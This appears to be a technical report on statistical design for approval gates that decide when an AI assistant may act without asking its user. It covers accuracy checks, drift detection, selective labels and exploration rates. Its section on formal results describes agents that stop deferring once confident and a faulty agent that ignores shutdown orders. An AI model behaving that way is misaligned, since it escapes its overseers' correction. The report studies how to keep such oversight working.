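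The usual textbook margin of error is unreliable for a short record that contains some misses. For an assistant with 11 matches in 12, it gives a range from 76% to an impossible 107%. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this margin for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models and found that the margin was too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The margin also shrinks to zero when every answer is right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that gives a range from 65% to 99% for 11 matches in 12.

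A stricter gate could require the lower limit on accuracy, rather than the observed match rate, to reach 85%. This would prevent most lucky passes, but it would also hold back good assistants. Getting 19 right in a row would meet this standard, but an assistant with a true accuracy of 95% has only a 38% chance of doing so. Two misses in 40 labels would also meet it, and the same assistant has a 68% chance of doing at least that well. Ruth would supply those labels quickly because the gate would be sending her everything, though the assistant was meant to spare her those questions. The calculation also assumes that the gate tests only once, after a number of labels chosen in advance. A gate that tested after every label would need a stricter limit.

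All these figures assume that labels are independent. Ten plans from one project may share a template, so a match on one makes a match on the others likely. Prati and de Faria measured the effect of such clustering on two standard data sets. It multiplied the variance of an accuracy estimate by about 8.8 for electricity-market data but by only 1.04 for airline data. They caution that the larger figure may include some real change over time. If a factor of 8.8 applied at Ruth's gate, 100 labels would give an accuracy estimate only as precise as one from about 11 independent labels.

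### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the assistant has matched 95 of Ruth's 100 answers when she starts requiring a rollback step, and its accuracy falls to 50%. After *k* more labels, its cumulative match rate will average

(95 + 0.5*k*) / (100 + *k*).

This falls below 0.85 when *k* exceeds 28.6, so detection takes about 29 labels. At a 15% exploration rate, collecting 29 labels takes about 193 decisions. The assistant makes 164 of these alone and gets about 82 wrong without Ruth seeing them. These are averages, and chance would make detection earlier in some cases and later in others.

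TeaParty's documentation describes this kind of record, with running counts of correct predictions and total predictions for each context. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) gives a simpler example of the same weakness. A program gets 90 of its first 100 predictions right, then 3 of the next 10 after conditions change. Its overall record is 93 out of 110, or almost 85%, although its accuracy since the change is 30%.

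The longer an assistant has done well, the longer a cumulative record takes to reveal that it no longer does. With *n* old labels at accuracy *A* and a new accuracy *B*, the number of further labels needed is about

*n* × (*A* − 0.85) / (0.85 − *B*).

With 1,000 old labels instead of 100, detecting the same fall to 50% would take about 286 new labels. By then, the assistant would have made about 810 wrong decisions on its own.

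A small fall in accuracy can do more harm than a collapse because it takes longer to show up in the match rate. If accuracy drops from 95% to 80% after 100 labels, the match rate needs about 200 more labels to reach the threshold. Collecting them takes 1,333 decisions, and the assistant makes about 227 unreviewed errors in that time, compared with 82 after the fall to 50%. This matters because TeaParty's designers expect human preferences to drift gradually or move back and forth, which is harder to detect than a sudden change.

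Wang and colleagues suggest a sliding window, which counts only recent labels, or a fading factor, which gives older labels less weight. With a window of the last 20 labels, when accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the average drops below 85% after about 5 new labels. In a busy context, collecting those labels takes 33 decisions, and the assistant gets about 14 of them wrong while acting alone.

| Plans in the context | Cumulative record: time to detect | Wrong decisions made alone | 20-label window: time to detect | Wrong decisions made alone |
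|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a day | 5.5 weeks | 82 | 1 week | 14 |
| 1 a day | 19 weeks | 53 | 3 weeks | 9 |
| 1 every 5 days | 43 weeks | 16 | 7 weeks | 3 |

The window is faster because it relies on less evidence, so it also raises more false alarms. An assistant is suspended if it has four or more misses in a 20-label window. The chance of this in a given window is 1.6% for an assistant with a true accuracy of 95%, and 13% for one with a true accuracy of 90%, which is still above the threshold. Shortening the window to 10 labels would speed up detection but suspend the 95% assistant 9% of the time.

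Fading has the same trade-off. Prati and de Faria show that if each new label multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by α, the average is about as reliable as one based on (1 + α)/(1 − α) independent labels. TeaParty's older gate used a running average with an α of 0.7, which, ignoring the extra weight on corrections, made it about as reliable as an average of 5.7 independent labels.

The staleness guard helps little here. When the guard sends Ruth a plan after her change of mind, the assistant still has an even chance of predicting her answer correctly. If the assistant is wrong, its record drops from 95 in 100 to 95 in 101, or 94%, which easily passes the accuracy check. Her answer also restarts the clock, so the assistant gets another seven days of autonomy whether its prediction was right or wrong.

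The gate would work better if it also sent Ruth the next five plans after a missed probe. In a busy context, the first missed probe would come about 13 decisions after accuracy fell to 50%. With the five extra labels, accuracy over the 20-label window would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of falling below the threshold. While the assistant remained 95% accurate, this rule would ask Ruth only about 30 extra questions per 1,000 plans.

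### When the record mixes two kinds of label

The calculations so far assume that the assistant is always confident. In practice, it also sends Ruth plans that it is unsure about. If the gate combines all her answers into one record, its estimate of how accurate the assistant is when it acts alone can be badly wrong.

Suppose a context has had 1,000 plans. The assistant was unsure about 300, so Ruth answered all of them. It was confident about the other 700, and 15% of these, or 105, went to her as probes. The record therefore holds 405 labels.

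| Accuracy when unsure (300 plans) | Accuracy when confident (700 plans) | Match rate over all 405 labels | Result of the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 93% | Passes |
| 60% | 95% | 69% | Fails |

The first row could arise if the assistant hesitated over simple plans that looked new but confidently approved familiar database moves after Ruth's requirements for them had changed. The assistant decided 595 plans alone and got about 119 wrong. The pooled record still shows 93% because the 300 easy labels outnumber the 105 probes.

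In the second row, the assistant asks about hard plans and is right on 95% of the rest, but the gate still suspends it. Ruth then answers every plan, so the match rate on new labels is the average over all plans, including the hard ones. That average is (180 + 665)/1,000, or 84.5%, which is just below the threshold, so the assistant could stay suspended indefinitely.

Statisticians have studied this problem in other fields. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart conditions from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising "selective labels" in machine learning in 2017, for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. It traces a similar problem in medicine, "verification bias", to Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, the results can misrepresent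 how accurate a cheaper test is for everyone.

Prati and de Faria analyse a lender in a position similar to the gate's. The lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but it learns about rejected applicants only through random audits. Combining the two sets of results gives a biased estimate. The audits alone give an unbiased estimate for the group they sample, but from a smaller sample.

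The simplest remedy at Ruth's gate is therefore to keep a separate record for plans the assistant would otherwise have decided alone. The assistant would fail in the first row of the table, where that record would show 84 matches in 105 probes (80%), and pass in the second, where it would average 95%. The record should also include plans escalated by the staleness guard, if the assistant was confident about them before the guard lowered its confidence. The guard escalates these plans because of elapsed time, regardless of their content, and they supply most of the evidence in quiet contexts. They could mislead only if the first plan after a quiet week tended to be easier or harder than usual.

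Another remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. A probe with a 15% chance of selection stands for 1/0.15, or 6.7, confident plans, while a plan that was certain to go to Ruth stands only for itself. The estimated accuracy is

(sum of the weights of correct predictions) / (sum of all weights).

If the gate weights every labeled plan in the first row, it gets (294 + 560)/1,000, or 85.4%, which is the assistant's true accuracy over all 1,000 plans. The assistant would still pass, although it is right on only 80% of the plans it decides alone. The weights remove the bias in how the gate collected labels, but the gate must still exclude plans that the assistant would have referred to Ruth anyway.

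Matches need weighting when the gate probes some confident plans more often than others. Suppose 200 of the 700 confident plans were borderline, and the assistant was right on 65% of those and 86% of the other 500. If the gate probed 30% of the borderline plans and 10% of the rest, it would collect 60 labels with 39 matches from the borderline plans and 50 labels with 43 matches from the rest. The raw match rate is 82 in 110, or 75%. Dividing each group's matches by its probe rate gives (39/0.3 + 43/0.1)/700, which is the correct 80%.

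Choosing labels unequally can be worth the trouble. *Active Testing* (2021) shows that deliberately choosing the most informative cases to label can give a more precise accuracy estimate for the same number of labels, as long as the selection is random and the weights correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) sets out the correction for a fixed batch of *N* cases from which a reviewer labels *M*. If the *m*-th case had a chance *q* of being the next one drawn, its weight is

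1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

When every remaining case is equally likely, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1, so the formula reduces to an ordinary average. Ruth could use this method for a Friday review of plans the assistant had approved during the week, though the review would come too late to stop a harmful plan. A gate that must decide on each plan as it arrives has no fixed batch to draw from, so it would use simple inverse weights.

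Prati and de Faria propose filling in missing labels with the model's own calibrated probabilities. This would be risky at an approval gate because the error in their estimate depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, and the assistant's calibration on confident plans is what Ruth needs to check.

Separate scoring and weighting both require the gate to record why it escalated each plan, the assistant's confidence before any cap, and the chance of selection. TeaParty's documentation lists the prediction, Ruth's response and the date among the fields in its saved records, but not the reason for escalation. The planned convergence study would measure how many escalations came from exploration, so TeaParty's developers intend to record at least some of this information.

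Even with correct scoring, 84 matches in 105 probes give a Wilson interval of 71% to 87% for the assistant's accuracy. After 1,000 plans, Ruth would have good reason to suspect that the assistant was below the 85% threshold, but she could not be sure.

### How finely to divide the contexts

Checking accuracy separately in narrow contexts prevents success on web pages from masking failure on database moves, but it leaves fewer labels for each context. Suppose Ruth's projects produce 200 plans a week, divided evenly among the contexts.

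| Number of contexts | Plans per context each week | Weeks until a context has 10 labels | Plans decided alone before the accuracy check starts, all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.3 | 57 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.7 | 283 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.2 | 538 |
| 40 | 5 | 8.0 | 1,196 |

With 40 contexts, each one gets about 1.25 labels a week, so it takes eight weeks to collect ten. By then the assistant has decided almost 1,200 plans alone with no accuracy check in force. Collecting 19 labels, the minimum needed to support 85% accuracy, would take 15 weeks.

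Merging contexts lets the accuracy check start sooner but can hide a context where the assistant is often wrong. If the assistant is 95% accurate in four of five equally busy contexts and 50% accurate in the fifth, its combined accuracy is 86%, which passes the check. In the fifth context, it decides about 34 plans a week alone and gets about 17 wrong.

A compromise is partial pooling, which estimates accuracy in each context from its own labels and from results in related ones. Bowyer and colleagues use a suitable model for test questions that come in groups. Each group has its own accuracy, which varies around a shared average θ, and a number *d* sets how closely the groups resemble each other. They use the model to estimate the shared average, but it also gives an estimate for a single group:

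(*d* × θ + correct predictions) / (*d* + labels).

In effect, each context starts with *d* imaginary labels at the average accuracy. Suppose θ is 93% and *d* is 10. If the assistant gets only 2 of its first 4 predictions right in a new context, its estimated accuracy there is (9.3 + 2)/14, or 81%, and the gate can suspend the assistant there six labels before TeaParty's check would start. If it gets 3 of 4 right, the estimate is 88% and it can continue. As labels accumulate, the context's own results outweigh the imaginary labels, so getting 50 of 100 predictions right gives an estimate of 54%.

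The risk comes at the beginning, when a context with no labels gets an estimate of 93%. An assistant could then gain autonomy over database moves because it was good at web pages. The estimates also depend heavily on *d*. If contexts differ greatly and *d* is 1, the estimate from 2 matches in 4 is 59% instead of 81%. Ruth has too few contexts at first to estimate *d* well. A cautious gate would share results only among tasks with similar risks and require a few labels from each context before letting the assistant act.

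*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes that sharing evidence between tasks can also depend on how similar the tasks are. In Ou's simulation, a gate that shared evidence between similar actions was right 98.7% of the time about writing a file to a test directory, although it had never asked about that case. A gate that learned about each tool separately was right 66.7% of the time. The simulated supervisor followed rules based on the same kinds of risk attributes that the sharing gate could observe, so a real person's preferences might transfer less well. Ou also tried giving old evidence less weight, but this does not in itself produce new questions.

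### Why rare, severe errors need a fixed rule

In a busy context, a 15% exploration rate misses any given plan 85% of the time. This is acceptable for estimating how often the assistant makes ordinary mistakes, because the next mistake provides another chance to learn, but it is poor protection against a plan that would permanently delete Ruth's customer records.

Suppose one plan in 200 could do such damage, or about one a week at Ruth's workload. Prati and de Faria give a formula for the chance that reviewers see no example of a rare kind of case in a run of *W* cases. If the kind makes up a share *p* of cases and reviewers check a random share *b*, the chance is (1 − *pb*)^*W*. If Ruth checks 15% of plans, her chance of seeing none of the five or so dangerous plans in five weeks, or 1,000 plans, is (1 − 0.005 × 0.15)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 47%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 4,000 plans.

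Finding no severe errors in 105 probes is only weak evidence that the assistant makes none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3" that drug-safety specialists use for a similar problem: if none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 105 probes, the limit is 2.9%, which would allow as many as 17 severe errors among the 595 plans the assistant decided alone.

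Giving dangerous plans their own context helps, because the staleness guard escalates a larger share of plans in contexts that come up rarely. With one dangerous plan a week, the two guards would send Ruth 56% of them instead of 15%, but 44% would still go unreviewed. Raising the exploration rate to 95% in every context would catch most dangerous plans, but Ruth would have to answer 190 questions a week instead of 30.

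A fixed rule that always asks Ruth about plans that delete data would add about one question a week. The rule should depend on what the plan does, not on the assistant's confidence or record, and should apply even when the gate is set never to ask. TeaParty's "always" mode is too broad because it covers an entire gate, so Ruth would also have to answer every question about web pages there. The gate should keep the resulting labels out of the record for ordinary plans, because they would bias it in the same way as labels from plans the assistant was unsure about.

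The rule covers only dangers that someone has thought to list. If a plan in a busy context would cause irreversible damage in a way not on the list, and the assistant is confident in the plan, the chance that Ruth sees it before the assistant acts is still 15%.

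## What formal results prove, and what they assume

Each of the three safeguards makes an agent ask a person even when it is confident enough to act alone. Mathematical results explain why a learning agent needs such external rules, and some guarantee how well it can perform with them. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the person and the decisions. Approval gates most often violate the assumption that the person's answers follow a fixed pattern.

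### Why a confident agent stops asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure how good a particular action would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has a plan in this game. The plan is worth 10 to her if it is good and −3 if it is bad, and *p* is the probability that it is bad. Acting at once is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 3*p* on average. If Ruth stops every bad plan and allows every good one, asking is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. The gain from asking is therefore 3*p*, which falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain that the plan is good.

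| Chance the plan is bad | Value of acting | Value of asking | Gain from asking | Gain if Ruth also stops 5% of good plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 9.35 | 9.5 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it if the human ever makes a mistake. In the last column of the table, Ruth sometimes stops good plans, so a confident assistant serves her better by not asking. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

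When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her overrides would cause if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a related kind of agent will obey a shutdown request. Two of the conditions are that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. An approval gate can easily fail the second of these. For example, Ruth might reject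 a plan because of a customer's phone call that her assistant doesn't know about.

The game has no penalty for asking. If each question subtracts 1 from the robot's payoff, asking is worthwhile only when 3*p* is greater than 1, which is the cost rule from the start of this report. The game also ends after one decision, so it leaves out the value of anything the robot could learn for later ones. A probe on a plan with a 5% chance of being bad has an expected gain of 0.15 and a penalty of 1, so an agent that weighed only the current decision would never send one. The case for probes therefore depends entirely on their value for later decisions.

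Making an agent permanently doubtful is a poor substitute. In a version of the game where the robot sees a noisy signal of the human's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. TeaParty's caps avoid most of this loss of usefulness because they lower the agent's confidence only on selected decisions.

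### When the agent is certain and wrong

An agent can also stop asking because it is certain of something false. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. A robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

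The result changes when the model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations where ten features determined the reward, robots that were missing some features could do worse than blindly obedient ones, and they disobeyed more often than they should have. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually gained the full benefit of autonomy. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few. At Ruth's gate, the missing feature might be whether a plan has a rollback step. An assistant that ignored this couldn't explain why she approved some database moves and rejected others.

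The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, treating each as if it were the only one, works out which preferences would best explain it. A robot with the right features can nearly always find preferences that make a single order the best choice. If the robot often can't find such preferences, it obeys all later orders too. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

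The test resembles TeaParty's accuracy check, which also starts at ten interactions, but the robot takes it only once. If Ruth began to care about rollback steps in the second month, a test in the first month would not detect the problem, but an accuracy check that continues to receive probes could detect it.

Four months later, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argued that errors in an agent's design could defeat both its incentive to obey and the ten-order test. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a human wants while trying to help. In one example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and ignores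 an instruction to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could gain from the system under any strategy.

If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action first and then shutdown. This plan has a value of 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The protection still fails if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can shut it down.

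Carey objects that an agent could pass the ten-order test while treating two different actions as the same. It would see the human choose the better action every time and record a perfect match, then always perform the worse one when acting alone. An approval gate could make the same mistake if it stored Ruth's "approve once you have added a rollback step" as "approve". The assistant would have a perfect record and then approve plans without the step. The accuracy check should therefore compare Ruth's whole answer, including any changes she requires, with what the assistant would have let happen.

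*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as whether it is a feature or a bug that such an agent treats a shutdown command as evidence about what the human wants. For an approval gate, Carey's practical advice is more useful than an answer to that question. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the rest is badly wrong. TeaParty's checks on dates and counts are simple enough to do this, as long as the agent can't change the records or act without going through the gate. An assistant with its own database password would not meet that condition.

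*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another reason to keep such rules separate. It proves that, across a class of problems that includes shutdown and tampering with its own reward, an agent maximising a single reward total can't satisfy all five standard requirements for accepting correction. It instead gives safety its own reward functions and ranks them above the task reward.

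### Competence-aware systems

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, made human permission part of how an agent gains autonomy. Their agent plans a route to a goal and chooses both an action and a level of autonomy at each step. In their main example there are four levels:

| Level | What the human does | Feedback the agent can receive |
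|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or refuses before the agent acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The agent keeps a list of the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. It also learns a feedback model, which estimates how likely the human is to approve, refuse or take over. Its planner picks the permitted action and level that minimize the combined cost of the task and the human's time. This isn't always the highest permitted level. If a supervisor would have to stop half of a robot's street crossings, the total may be lower when the robot asks first.

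The agent also tries levels next to its current one, and is more likely to try those it expects to cost less. Basich and colleagues' gated exploration requires it to get a human's permission before using a level that is not yet on its list. Weber and Taneja similarly require authorisation before promotion, but the permission in gated exploration can be as narrow as one action in one situation. TeaParty's gate has no equivalent permission step.

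Their theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually choose the cheapest level for every action in every situation, whatever its feedback model predicted at the start. It requires that:

- the agent can reach the cheapest level from its starting level through neighbouring levels that the human would sometimes permit;
- no combination of situation and action is starved, meaning that feedback on it never permanently stops; and
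- the human's answers come from a fixed distribution, so that the agent's estimates can settle on the true frequencies.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback on every situation. As feedback accumulates, the agent's estimates approach the human's true answer rates, until one more answer has almost no value. At that point the agent can tell which level has the lowest cost. Because it always has some chance of trying a neighbouring level, it eventually reaches the lowest-cost level, and exploration ends.

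The theorem measures success by the human's feedback, not by whether the agent's actions are good. If Ruth approved every plan without reading it, the agent would learn that she always approves and could move to unsupervised autonomy. The theorem would still hold, even though her approvals would not be evidence that the plans were good.

Basich and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot delivering packages on a campus. The robot had to learn from feedback which doors it could open alone and which street crossings were safe. Door colours had different meanings in different buildings, and the robot could not perceive that visibility was poor at some crossings. The table shows averages over ten runs of each experiment.

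| Delivery task | Feedback signals | Share of states with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| Same start and destination every time | About 275 | Nearly 100% on routes still in use, about 90% on the whole map |
| Random start and destination | About 375 | Nearly 100% on the whole map |

With one fixed delivery, the robot settled on a route after about 150 episodes and stopped visiting most of the map. Even among states it had visited at least once, about 10% still had the wrong level. With random deliveries, the robot took about 450 episodes to get close to 100% of levels right, but it kept returning to every part of the campus. A third simulation, of a car passing an obstacle in its lane, got almost 90% right with fewer than 60 signals.

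In the simulations, which involved no real people, the robot asked for approval on 46% of its actions in the first episode of the fixed task. By episode 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the human. In the model, the robot gets no feedback in either case, so it would not have detected a change in the human's preferences.

Random probes can replace the condition that every situation keeps getting labels. Every plan the assistant would have decided alone has a 15% chance of reaching Ruth, so any kind of plan that keeps arriving will keep producing labels. The staleness guard also keeps labels coming from quiet contexts, but it is less reliable for particular kinds of plan. For example, if database moves always follow a web-page change in the same context, the guard may repeatedly send Ruth the web-page change and never the database move.

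No guard can make Ruth's answers follow a fixed distribution. A gate can at best rely on a window of recent labels, which describes her current view only if her preferences stay roughly constant over the time it covers. By the earlier calculations, a context with five plans a day produces a label every 1.3 days, so a 20-label window covers about 26 days. With one plan every five days, it covers about seven months. The staleness limit ensures only that at least one label is recent.

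Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers will change at first as they learn what a system can do, but expect the answers to settle as long as the system's abilities stay fixed. That is reasonable for a robot that opens doors, but less so for an assistant whose language model may be replaced every few months.

### Learning when only some decisions produce labels

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, studied a learner that sorts good apples from bad and gets feedback only on the apples it accepts. An approval gate gets this feedback only when it asks for approval, so labels are missing for the actions it lets the assistant take alone.

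A simple calculation shows how much a gate should explore if preferences never change. Suppose the assistant needs *M* corrections to learn Ruth's preferences in a context. With an exploration rate *e*, she sees one in every 1/*e* of its confident mistakes, so it makes about *M*/*e* of them before it has learned everything. Over *T* decisions, probes cost *eTI* and mistakes cost (*M*/*e*)*F*, where *I* and *F* are the costs of a question and a false approval. The total is lowest when

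*e* = √(*MF* / *TI*).

With ten corrections to learn and a false approval three times as bad as a question, the best exploration rate is 17% for 1,000 decisions, 5.5% for 10,000 and 1.7% for 100,000. A gate that will run longer can explore less because the mistakes it makes while learning are spread over more decisions.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more realistic version. A language model answers each query and gives a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to human experts. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the query to the experts, and only after the query has waited in a queue. It also has to learn, as it runs, how accurate the model is at each confidence level.

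A system that relies on its running averages can permanently overestimate a model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right only half the time at some confidence level, and acting alone is worthwhile only when accuracy is above two thirds. The system sends its first query at that level to an expert. If the model's answer was right, which has a 50% chance, the running average is 100%. The system then accepts every later answer at that level, so it never receives the labels that would correct the average.

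The solution that Saketos and colleagues propose is to act on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. For a confidence level with *N* labels and an observed accuracy *a*, the system uses the lowest accuracy *q* that satisfies

*N* × [*a* ln(*a*/*q*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*))] ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*.

The expression in square brackets measures how poorly a true accuracy of *q* fits the observed accuracy. If all *N* predictions are right, the lowest *q* is exp(−(ln *T* + ln ln *T*)/*N*). With 1,000 decisions, no waiting time and a false approval three times as bad as a question, the assistant would need 22 correct predictions in a row at a given confidence level before it could act alone. If a false approval were 100 times as bad, it would need 880.

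The guarantee limits regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew the accuracies from the start. With *K* confidence levels, regret grows no faster than about √(*KT*), or in proportion to *K* ln *T* if every accuracy is clearly above or below the level at which acting becomes worthwhile. In both cases, the extra loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general.

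The experiments tested the method on questions from two mathematics collections and one medical collection, using two small Qwen models. The confidence score was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Over 100,000 queries on the medical questions, treating the score as the true probability of being right led to between 20 and 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, treating it this way was competitive with the standard version of the method. A gate should therefore use labels to learn how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, separately for each kind of task.

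The best policy also sends the experts fewer questions when their queue is long, because each new question delays the others. This raises the same concern as the earlier example of Ruth, who sees the fewest plans when she is busy and has the least time to notice mistakes.

A deployed gate shares this model's hardest features, because its labels are selective and often late. But it violates the assumptions that the experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. The scale also differs. TeaParty's designers estimated 50 to 200 gate interactions over the system's lifetime.

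The assumption that accuracy stays fixed matters most. The pessimistic estimate protects against a lucky start but not against drift. Once the estimate is high enough, the system stops asking about that confidence level. In the version without a queue, it never asks again, so a later fall in accuracy would go undetected.

### Why exploration cannot fall to zero

Many learning methods explore less over time, because each new observation adds less to what they know. Suppose Ruth's gate probed its *t*-th decision with probability 1/*t*. After 1,000 decisions, the chance of no probe in the next 1,000 would be

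(1000/1001) × (1001/1002) × … × (1999/2000) = 1/2.

If Ruth started requiring rollback steps at decision 1,001, exploration would have an even chance of producing no evidence of the change before decision 2,001.

Garivier and Moulines (2011), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, turn this idea into a general limit for slot machines whose payouts can change without warning. A gambler who rarely tries a machine that used to pay badly may take a long time to notice that it has improved. They prove that in the worst case, the gambler's loss over *T* plays must grow at least in proportion to √*T*, whereas with fixed payouts it can grow as slowly as ln *T*. Two methods almost reach this limit, one by giving less weight to old results and the other by counting only those in a recent window.

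Under the earlier formula, if Ruth's preferences change once every *L* decisions and the assistant needs *M* new corrections after each change, the best exploration rate is √(*MF*/*LI*). This rate doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, so it no longer falls as the gate keeps running. With *M* = 10 and *F*/*I* = 3, TeaParty's 15% is the best rate if preferences change about every 1,330 decisions, or roughly every nine months at five decisions a day. If they changed every 300 decisions, the best rate would be 32%.

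These figures depend on guesses about how often people change their minds and how many corrections each change requires. They support keeping the exploration rate constant, but not setting it at 15% in particular. They also depend on the assumption that a change affects decisions often enough for probes to find it. If a change affects only one plan in 200, the first informative probe at 15% exploration comes after about 1,330 decisions on average.

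### Adjusting to labels that arrive at random

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a robot to learn from a teacher who changes strategy and gives feedback only some of the time. It builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a single prediction with a range of possible answers and adjusts the size of that range so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The robot asks for help when the range becomes too wide.

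The robot experiments use ranges of movement, but Zhao and colleagues note that the method also extends to discrete choices. At Ruth's gate, it could work as follows:

1. For each possible answer, the assistant computes a score of 1 minus the probability it gives that answer. If it gives "approve" 70% and "reject" 30%, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The gate keeps every answer whose score is no higher than a threshold *q*. If only one answer remains, the assistant acts on it. If both remain, the gate asks Ruth.
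3. When Ruth answers, the gate sets *err* to 1 if her answer was outside the set and to 0 if it was inside. It then updates the threshold:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + (γ/*p*ₜ) × (*err* − α).

4. When there is no answer from Ruth, *q* stays the same.

Here α is the miss rate Ruth accepts, γ is a step size and *p*ₜ is the probability that the gate obtains a label for this decision. Suppose α is 10%, γ is 0.02 and the threshold *q* is 0.6. For the plan above, only "approve" remains, so the assistant would act alone. But a probe, which had a 15% chance of occurring, sends the plan to Ruth, and she rejects it. The threshold rises by (0.02/0.15) × 0.9 = 0.12, to 0.72. If another plan with the same probabilities arrives, both answers remain, so the gate sends it to Ruth.

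The assistant must now ask about every such plan, so *p*ₜ is 1 and each answer inside the set lowers the threshold by only 0.002. The assistant can act alone on such a plan again only after 11 of these answers. One missed probe therefore leads to a run of questions, similar to the earlier suggestion to send Ruth the next five plans after a miss.

Dividing by *p*ₜ corrects for the missing labels as the inverse weights described earlier do, so a probe with a 15% chance of being asked moves the threshold 6.7 times as far as a question the gate was certain to ask. The average movement is then the same as if Ruth had answered every question. Since the threshold can't rise or fall without limit, its upward and downward movements must nearly cancel over a long period, which happens only when the miss rate is close to α.

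With a constant step size and scores between 0 and 1, the guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give is that after *T* decisions the miss rate differs from α by at most

(1/γ + 1/*p*) / *T*,

where *p* is the smallest chance of getting a label. They state this for any sequence of decisions, but it can hold only on average over the random choice of which labels arrive. In an unlucky run with no labels, the threshold would never move and the miss rate could be anything. Even on average, the guarantee takes time to become useful. With the figures above, it allows a difference of 28 percentage points after 200 decisions, and it takes about 1,130 decisions to bring this down to five.

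Zhao and colleagues first tested the update rule on price data, including Amazon's share price, with labels available only 10% of the time. With a small or medium step size, the ranges contained the true value close to the intended 90% of the time. They then simulated a robot arm placing a cup, with a teacher who changed the target location at the fifth of 15 deployment episodes. The teacher gave feedback on a random 20% of steps, and this percentage works like an exploration rate.

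After the change, the share of steps with teacher feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% under the new method. It stayed at about 30% under a competing method, which asks for feedback when several trained models disagree. When the teacher moved the target in three smaller shifts, the new method asked more often than the competitor only after the second shift, although the new method's ranges missed the right action less often throughout. When the teacher did not change, the two methods asked about equally often.

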